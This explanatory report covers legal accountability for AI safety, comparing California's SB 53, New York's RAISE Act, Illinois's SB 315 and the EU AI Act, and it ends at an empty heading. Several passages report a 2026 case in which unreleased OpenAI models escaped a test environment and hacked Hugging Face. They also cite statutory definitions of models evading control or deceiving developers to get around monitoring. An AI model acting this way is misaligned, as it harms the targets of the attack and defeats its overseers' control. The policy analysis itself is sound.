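# Legal accountability for AI safety: what the law requires and how it is enforced

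## What it means to be accountable in law

Legal accountability for AI safety consists of the arrangements that let outside bodies make an AI company answer for the risks and harms of its systems. It applies to developers, which train AI models or build AI systems, and to deployers, such as banks and hospitals, which use those systems in their own work or services. Developers already publish a good deal about safety voluntarily. A safety framework sets out how a company will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the company's tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The European Union and some American states now legally require parts of this practice. The usefulness of these documents to outsiders depends largely on who can question them and what happens to the company if they are false.

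### Bovens's definition, tried on a system card

Most writers on AI now use a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is little more than good conduct. Bovens wanted a way to establish whether European officials and agencies answered to anyone. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or, in some settings, a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

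Scholars had disagreed about whether accountability requires consequences, and some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens held that the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The definition still refers to "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can secure redress.

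Suppose a developer releases a model with a long system card, in which it reports that testers tried and failed to get the model's help with a biological weapon. No statute required the card, no agency may ask for the test records, and no one can penalise the company if the testing was careless. The card explains the company's conduct to some extent, but it is addressed to the public at large, and Bovens requires an explanation to a specific forum. The company can also ignore questions from outside researchers. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, so the company does face some risk, but probably a small one while the evidence that could embarrass it stays on its own servers.

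The same card, with the same wording, would become an account in Bovens's sense if a statute required the company to publish it and an attorney general could demand the test records and sue over false statements.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, holds that an accountability relation exists only when five elements are present: an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications. In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) are more lenient about what an accountability regime must do. They name four goals (compliance, reporting, oversight and enforcement) and treat a regime that lacks one of them as a surrogate for accountability rather than as no accountability at all. But they hold that the relation itself requires the actor to recognise the forum's authority, since otherwise its reports are voluntary. The forum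 must also be able to question the actor, and its scrutiny must limit what the actor can do with its power. They argue that someone accountable only to themselves is not accountable at all. This counts against a safety committee whose members the chief executive appoints and can remove, because external accountability needs a forum that the company neither controls nor can dismiss.

Their example is a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans. The bank answers to the customer for how the system scores creditworthiness. If the system relied on discriminatory data, the customer can ask for an explanation and may get the decision revised. The example also shows why a standard has to exist first, because without a rule against discrimination the customer would have no grounds for complaint. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) makes this point most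 forcefully. Accountability can verify that a company complied with a standard, but it cannot supply the standard, and for AI the standards are often new or disputed. Having many competing standards can even make matters worse, because companies then choose the least burdensome ones.

### Responsibility, liability, transparency and answerability

Writers often use four neighbouring words as if they meant the same thing.

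- Responsibility ties a person to a duty or an outcome. The engineer whose job is to test a model before release is responsible for the tests, even if nobody ever asks about them.
- Liability is responsibility that the law backs with a sanction or a duty to compensate. A hospital is liable if it must pay a patient whom it injured by acting on a faulty AI diagnosis.
- Transparency is the openness of information. A developer that posts its test results on its website is transparent.
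- Answerability is the giving of reasons to someone entitled to them. A developer's head of safety who explains a release decision to a legislative committee is answering for it, whatever the committee does next.

Scholars disagree about how accountability relates to responsibility, liability and answerability. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats responsibility and liability as parts of accountability. Novelli and colleagues use "answerability" for the whole relation between actor and forum, while *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses it only for the first step, in which the actor gives its reasons, before any debate or sanction. The narrower meaning is more useful for discussing AI companies because it separates giving reasons from submitting to judgement, which they do far less readily.

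The distinctions between accountability and transparency, and between accountability and blame, matter a great deal in law. Bovens saw transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information can be public without any particular body having to scrutinise it. A company can also be accountable without being to blame. Lechterman cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum for the view that a person may have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did, and some liability rules work exactly this way.

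### Who answers when many companies took part

A forum that finds misconduct inside an organisation can hold accountable the organisation, its head, any member, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens thought the proportionate approach was the fairest, but legal forums often choose the organisation so that they don't have to work out which employee did what. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, point out that individuals who had no direct part in a harm, such as corporate officers, may still have to answer for it because of their money, their position or their ability to explain it.

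With AI, the harder choice is usually which company to hold accountable. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a typical chain in which one company supplies training data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it (trains it further for a narrower purpose), a fourth deploys it, and a user then causes harm. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full sum from any one of the wrongdoers, and the wrongdoers must then divide the cost among themselves. Proving each company's share is difficult when the harmful output came from a model with billions of parameters.

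Such chains are common. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that rarely appear. In one entry, the Chinese company ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, so at least three companies are behind a single output. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and four had sources they could no longer check. The map leaves out private deals and does not measure how often an injured person fails to find the right company.

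Each company in a supply chain sees only part of it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why the organisation at the end of the chain may know nothing of a risk it is supposed to manage. A supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know that it created one. The risk may also come from how two suppliers' components interact, and appear only once the system is in use.

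This leaves room for excuses. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which the deployer blames an update to the base model and the developer blames the way the deployer built the model into a product. Statistical error is another excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent, whose makers can dismiss any single missed cancer as one of the errors they had predicted.

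Contracts can make it even less clear who is accountable. Cobbe and colleagues observe that companies selling AI as an online service tend to call themselves "processors" of data in their terms, a subordinate role with few duties under European data protection law, even though they control the technology. Europe's highest court has held that the facts outweigh such labels, but someone has to bring a case or open an investigation to establish the facts. Cobbe and colleagues also criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act, which could have made a customer who put an AI service to a new use responsible for training and testing it had never controlled, while leaving the company that did the training with no obligations.

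The problem is worse if the facts about a harm are unknowable than if they are merely unrecorded. Lechterman thinks that sometimes the contributors kept no records, which a rule could fix, and sometimes the causes are too intertwined for anyone to separate. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful, and regard tracing harm through reused models as a technical challenge that researchers can meet.

The legal proposals mostly try to put the burden on whoever has the knowledge. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* borrows from American law on cleaning up polluted sites, where each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. Under the same scheme, a deployer that removes a model's safeguards takes over liability from the developer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would have liability follow control, so that a company does not become responsible for a component it cannot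 control merely because a record names it as owner of the finished system. Shifting the burden of proof should work well where a developer has logs and is reluctant to show them, but it helps less where nobody knows what happened, because the loss then falls on whichever company the rule happens to name.

### Duties before harm and remedies after it

Some legal duties apply before anything has gone wrong, such as duties to test a model, report on it, or let an auditor examine it. Others arise afterwards, when a court or an agency makes a company pay or change its practices. Novelli and colleagues call these the proactive and reactive uses of accountability.

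Accountability and prevention overlap. Bovens insisted that accountability is retrospective, since an actor can account only for what it has done. A company that fails to run a required test has already done something it can be held accountable for, so a regulator can pursue it before the model has hurt anyone. This matters most for harms too large for any payment to make good. Remedies after harm can also help prevent it, because companies that expect courts and regulators to use them adjust their conduct to avoid a bad judgement.

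The law offers three main remedies after a harm. Damages are money for the injured person. A civil penalty is money a company pays to the state for breaking a law. It requires no criminal conviction and often no proof of injury. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court.

A claimant needs a legal ground to obtain a remedy. One such ground is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable company would have taken in the same position. Courts call the expected conduct the standard of care, and a developer that skipped tests its competitors routinely run might well fall below it. The claimant usually has to prove both the failure and that it caused the harm. For a large AI model, this requires at least expert help and may require access to the developer's own systems.

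Product liability makes a manufacturer legally responsible for harm caused by a defective product. Under strict liability, the claimant must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and their providers (the EU's word for developers) as manufacturers, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes.

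A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public has a right to, such as its safety, and a public official typically sues over it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI for public nuisance in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

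### Four kinds of forum

One body often asks the questions while another imposes the consequences. Bovens noted that audit offices can expose mismanagement but must usually leave it to a parliament to act. The roles are similarly divided in the California case. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the attorney general investigated the attack, concluded that it was "entirely foreseeable", and then sued. Only the judge can issue the orders the state wants.

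| Forum | What it can learn | What it can judge | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | The evidence the parties bring, including internal documents that a judge orders a company to hand over | Whether the company broke a law, a contract or a duty of care in the case at hand | Damages, civil penalties, injunctions |
| Regulators | Reports that the law requires, and records that the agency has power to demand | Whether the company complies with the rules the agency enforces | Penalties and orders, either directly or through a court |
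| Independent auditors | Whatever the company or a statute lets them see | Whether a claim or practice meets a stated standard | Usually nothing directly; others may act on a bad report |
| Public disclosure | What the company publishes | Whatever readers can check from outside | Bad publicity, lost customers, political pressure |

Opinions differ on the two lower rows. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that openness to the public can achieve public accountability directly, and that openness to auditors can achieve it indirectly. Bovens was more doubtful about the public as a forum, because interest groups and citizens' panels often cannot pass judgement or impose a sanction, and may not form a definite body that an organisation could report to. An auditor is a definite body, but it depends on others for access and enforcement.

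When an organisation answers to several forums, each applies its own criteria, and the organisation may satisfy one but fail another. Bovens called this the problem of many eyes. Lechterman cites a finding that the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but very poorly accountable to the people its decisions affect. An AI company can be in the same position. Its investors can question its directors and vote them out, but a person injured by its model may be unable to sue under the relevant safety statute, because the statute contains no private right of action and leaves enforcement entirely to officials.

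## What American statutes require of AI developers

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of AI models, so the American rules for developers come from three states. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it the following March. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, became law in July 2026. The Illinois House had passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

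The three laws share most of their wording, including their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a growing company's duties can change on 1 January.

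Frontier developers with less revenue need only publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each state's main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignored these duties would break the law but owe no penalty under that clause.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
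|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Model above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Same, but the framework must describe practices "in detail" | Same as California |
| Pre-release report | Due by the day of release; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
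| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Special rules for safety staff; general law for other employees | No clause of its own; general state law applies | Special rules for safety staff; any employee who reports a violation in good faith |
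| Audit | None | None | Independent audit every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

Law firms have summarised the Illinois start dates differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the state disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules as starting in 2027. But SB 315 sets a later date only for the framework and the audit. It gives no separate date for the model reports, the incident reports, the summaries of internal risk or the ban on false statements, so these should start with the act on 1 January 2027.

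Davis Wright Tremaine also argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. If so, the strictest version of each rule matters most. For example, a developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little from California's 15-day deadline.

### How the law binds a company to its own rules

SB 53 contains no test that a model has to pass. It instead requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework of its own. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, among them:

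- the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous
- the safeguards it applies above those thresholds
- how it decides whether to release a model
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of model weights (the numbers, set in training, that anyone who copies a model needs)
- the risks from using a model inside the company

The penalty clause then makes it a violation for the company to break its own framework.

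Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to sell any model that scores above a certain level on a bioweapons test until outside experts have tried to defeat its safeguards. It then releases such a model without that testing. Before 2026, critics could complain about the broken promise. Now the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. The state acts as what Bovens calls the forum, holding the company to a standard the company set itself.

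A separate rule bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The company in the example would also break this rule if it announced that the outside test had taken place.

Under SB 53, the company chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards, and no agency has to approve them. The law does not forbid a company from releasing a model it considers dangerous if its framework allows the release. The verb "approaches" is also undemanding, since a developer could probably meet the duty to describe how it approaches outside assessment by explaining that it seldom uses any.

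New York's wording is somewhat stricter. The RAISE Act requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the office could eventually require more specific frameworks. California's legislature gave no agency comparable power over what frameworks contain.

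The company can also amend its framework at any time, and SB 53 requires it to review the framework once a year. If a change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No official judges the justification, and there is no waiting period. The developer in the example could delete its promise about outside experts on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its justification a few weeks later. SB 53 doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime, though the company would surely argue for the new one.

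The amendment rule still has some value because it puts a weakened promise on the public record, with a date and a stated reason, where rivals, journalists and legislators can see it. But it does little about the incentive to promise less from the start, since a developer can be penalized for breaking a strict and specific promise but not for never making one.

Outsiders also see only part of the record. Companies may redact trade secrets, security details and a few other kinds of information from published documents if they give the reason and keep the original for five years. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, as are incident reports. The public will get anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

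### What counts as a catastrophe

The frameworks concern only catastrophic risk, which all three states define in nearly identical words. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The incident must also involve one of three things:

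- The model gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Much of the harm that people associate with AI falls outside this definition. If a chatbot encouraged sixty users to harm themselves over a year, the harm would not count because it would not come from a single incident. Discrimination in lending is not on the list. A cyberattack in which human hackers closely directed the model would probably fall outside too, however costly, because humans would have supervised it. The definition also excludes information that was already available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and a fall in a company's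 share price.

The duty to report uses a different term, "critical safety incident", with four meanings:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authority, and this results in "death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes "death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

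If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would therefore have nothing to report under this definition until somebody was hurt. The same would be true if a model escaped control and wiped a hospital's archives, provided that no patient was hurt, the damage stayed below $1 billion, and the escape did not meet the deception test.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the definition within seven months of SB 53 taking effect. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two unreleased OpenAI models involved had escaped an internal test environment. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That conclusion is easy to understand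 from the statute's text if nobody was injured. The deception test is more open to argument, since escaping a test environment could count as subverting a developer's controls, but someone would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

Constantin adds that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to extend it to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Incident reports under SB 53 already include whether the incident involved internal use, so the high bar for severity was probably at least as much of an obstacle as the models being unreleased.

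### Whistleblowers

Because companies write their own safety rules and file reports confidentially, employees are an important source of information about breaches. SB 53 gives special protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate, but the list does not include newspapers. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

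SB 53's whistleblower protection is fairly strong for employees who qualify. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and this is the only part of the law that a private person can enforce. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

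The weak point of the whistleblower protections in California's AI law is that they cover only safety staff. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) found that earlier drafts had covered every employee, contractor, board member and corporate officer, and that amendments in the first week of September 2025 narrowed the coverage. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways cover any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that the sponsors were trying to protect the public without unfairly exposing companies' trade secrets.

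SB 53's clause on retaliation covers warnings of danger and reports that the company broke the law, whether or not an incident has occurred. In both cases it requires reasonable cause rather than proof. San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far when it describes most protection as starting only after harm has occurred, although that is true of most of the listed critical safety incidents. SB 53 also preserves other employees' right to report violations under California's general whistleblower statute. Because breaking a safety framework is now a violation, an engineer with no safety role who sees the company break a promise in its framework can report it under that statute.

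The newspaper also cites 2024 Senate testimony by William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, who said departing staff would lose their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company. SB 53 now bars contracts that prevent safety staff from making a protected report, but not contracts that only prevent public criticism.

Illinois copied California's category of safety staff but left out the clauses on the burden of proof and lawyers' fees. It also amended its general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith. New York left whistleblower protection to existing state law, which San Francisco Public Press describes as protecting employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

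### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an outside check on whether a developer follows its framework, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later.

SB 315 requires the auditor to be competent to audit and to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may insist on security measures, such as limiting note-taking or having the auditor read documents only on its premises.

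The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

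The arrangement has three limits. First, the company chooses and pays its auditor, and no public body licenses or assigns one. Second, officials are entitled to see the report only "with redactions", so they may know less than the auditor. Third, the audit covers compliance only with the section of the act on frameworks, model reports and related statements. The auditor therefore checks whether the developer kept its promises, but need not assess whether those promises were adequate. The audit does not cover the separate section on reporting incidents to the state, although the auditor would still examine any promises in the framework about handling incidents.

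A developer faces no penalty for an unfavorable audit alone. But the audit can give the attorney general evidence that is otherwise hard to get, which can support a suit against the developer for violating its framework.

### One developer in three states

A hypothetical private company with steady revenue of $600 million a year trains a model with 2 x 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, and releases it in all three states on 1 March 2027.

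**California** already requires the company to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. By 1 March the company must publish a report on the model that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role in them. A detailed system card can serve as the report. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services its summaries of internal risk, normally every quarter, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must also notify its safety staff of their rights and give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

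**New York.** From 1 January 2027, the company must provide a detailed framework, the same kind of model report and the same summaries of internal risk. It must report incidents within 72 hours. Before it develops, deploys or operates the model in the state, it must file a statement naming its contacts and everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of the company. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the new office's running costs.

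From 1 January 2027, Illinois requires a similar statement from the company, renewed every year, along with a fee, the model report, the internal risk summaries and the whistleblower measures. The company must report incidents to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The state requires the framework and the first annual audit from 1 January 2028.

If the company broke its framework once, in June 2027, it could face penalties of up to $1 million each in California and New York, which together equal a third of one per cent of its yearly revenue. The penalty in Illinois is harder to predict for 2027, because the state's penalty for breaking a framework takes effect a year before its duty to have one. None of the three laws specifies how to count violations, so an attorney general might try to treat a repeated failure as several violations.

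If its revenue were $400 million, the same company would only have to provide a basic report on the model, report incidents, be truthful in its statements about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, respect whistleblowers' rights. If its model had been trained on 9 x 10^25 operations and it was not training a larger one, it would have no obligations under any of the three statutes.

A hospital or bank that only uses the model has no duties under these laws either. State duties on deployers come from separate legislation, which mostly concerns discrimination and personal data. The best-known example is Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI. As first passed, it required deployers that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against discrimination, assess the system's impact, inform the people affected and offer them an appeal. Colorado's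 legislature postponed the act in 2025 before these duties began, so the original text may not reflect a Colorado employer's current duties. Connecticut amended its data privacy law in 2025 to widen people's rights to opt out of automated profiling and to question its results.

### What SB 1047 would have added

California came close to enacting a much stricter law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. The bill would have required companies that build large models to test whether the models could cause catastrophes (Myrow, 2024, *California could be the first state to require standards*). It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its whistleblower clause covered contractors, advisers and board members as well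 as employees, according to San Francisco Public Press.

The ban on unreasonable risk is the largest difference from SB 53. It would have let a court judge a company by a standard that the company had not written and could not amend.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, which led to an expert working group. The group's report became the basis for SB 53.

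According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Wiener then amended SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. He dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. San Francisco Public Press adds that the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents fell from $10 million to $1 million.

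New York also dropped an audit requirement that had appeared in earlier drafts of its act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment cut the act's maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Illinois's audit clause restored an idea that both of the earlier states had considered and abandoned.

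### "Trust but verify" and its critics

Supporters of this light design call it "trust but verify", a phrase from the working group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the argument in full. It describes what it calls an evidence dilemma. If legislators write detailed rules too early, they may lock in bad ones, and if they wait, the public may suffer serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the basis for them, while government bodies check their claims and learn enough to write better rules later. One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

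*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The California legislature also justified SB 53 by finding that the leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but some reported too little or too inconsistently. Under the act, a large developer can no longer choose to stop publishing its framework.

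Critics reply that California's law relies on trust and includes little verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to start from media reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

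The text of SB 53 supports the critics on this point. It does not let any agency inspect a developer's tests, and the Office of Emergency Services mostly reviews what companies choose or are required to send it. To investigate a suspected breach, the attorney general's office must rely on whatever powers it already has. The Illinois audit fills part of this gap from 2028.

The small size of the penalties is a serious objection, but less so than it first looks, because a suit by the state would also cause bad publicity and could make internal documents public. Those consequences may worry a company more than a one-million-dollar fine, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue and might be far less than the company would gain by releasing a model a month early. But the state can sue only if somebody discovers the breach, so small penalties and weak verification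 make each other worse.

The hardest objection for supporters to answer is that developers write their own standards, so even a perfectly enforced SB 53 would hold a careless developer only to whatever weak standards it wrote for itself. Their best reply is that legislators will learn from the disclosures where firmer rules are needed. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Pho reports that Wiener now considers it a mistake to have chosen the narrower law over SB 1047.

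Some California legislators already want to go further. On the first day of the new session in December 2026, they introduced several bills, including proposals for independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A draft federal law could displace such rules. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that, in his view, one of the bills, AB 1, would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". He also endorsed SB 27, a more aggressive bill that would let the government limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities.

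## What European law requires of developers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers more companies than the American state laws do. One part applies to developers ("providers" in the Act) of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Another applies to developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as diagnostic tools and software that ranks job applicants. The duties of general-purpose model developers already apply, but in July 2026 lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act gives injured people no right to damages, so they have to rely on product liability law and the ordinary law of their own country.

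### Duties on model developers

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document their training, testing and evaluation results, and give the documentation to officials on request. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Open-source models are exempt from these requirements unless they pose a "systemic risk". All providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

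The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, covers harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely. The risk must be specific to the most capable models, but unlike the American definition of catastrophic risk, the Act's definition sets no minimum number of deaths. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no minimum revenue.

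Providers of these models have four further duties, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- monitor, report and address serious incidents
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity

The second duty, to reduce risk, is the biggest difference from California's SB 53. A developer in California has to follow its own safety framework, which it may rewrite, whereas the European duty applies whatever the framework contains. The Act doesn't specify how much developers must reduce risk, though, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code.

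### How the Code of Practice works

Independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list.

A signatory can use its adherence to the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate what *Article 55* calls "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states in its preamble that such codes create no presumption of conformity. Only formal European standards create that presumption, under which officials must treat a company as compliant until someone proves otherwise.

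The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to define measurable tiers of dangerous capability and the safeguards for each tier. The signatory must then decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and may develop, release or use the model only if they are. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. California's SB 53 contains no such rule. As in California, the company chooses the criteria, but under the Code it must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

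The AI Office also receives much more information than California's officials do. Signatories must send it their unredacted framework and, normally by the day of release, a full report on each model. The report has to contain all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Officials can use these samples to judge the quality of a test, which they couldn't do from a score alone. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them. The public receives only summaries, which signatories must publish "as necessary".

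The Code also requires outside testing before release. According to the summary of the relevant appendix in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), qualified independent evaluators must assess a model for systemic risk unless it is comparably safe to one already assessed, or the company cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

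After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access, unless the model again qualifies as comparably safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days. Unlike the Illinois auditor, these evaluators test the model itself, but the company chooses them, as it does in Illinois. The exception for comparably safe models could also cover many releases, because developers release many modest updates, but a company that uses it must justify doing so to the AI Office.

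The Code sets deadlines for a first incident report, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

A signatory whose model weights were stolen would therefore have to report the theft even if nobody was hurt, which California does not require. The attack on Hugging Face, which fell below SB 53's threshold, also seems to fit the European category of cybersecurity breaches. The models in that attack were unreleased, but the Code covers development before release.

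### The AI Office's powers

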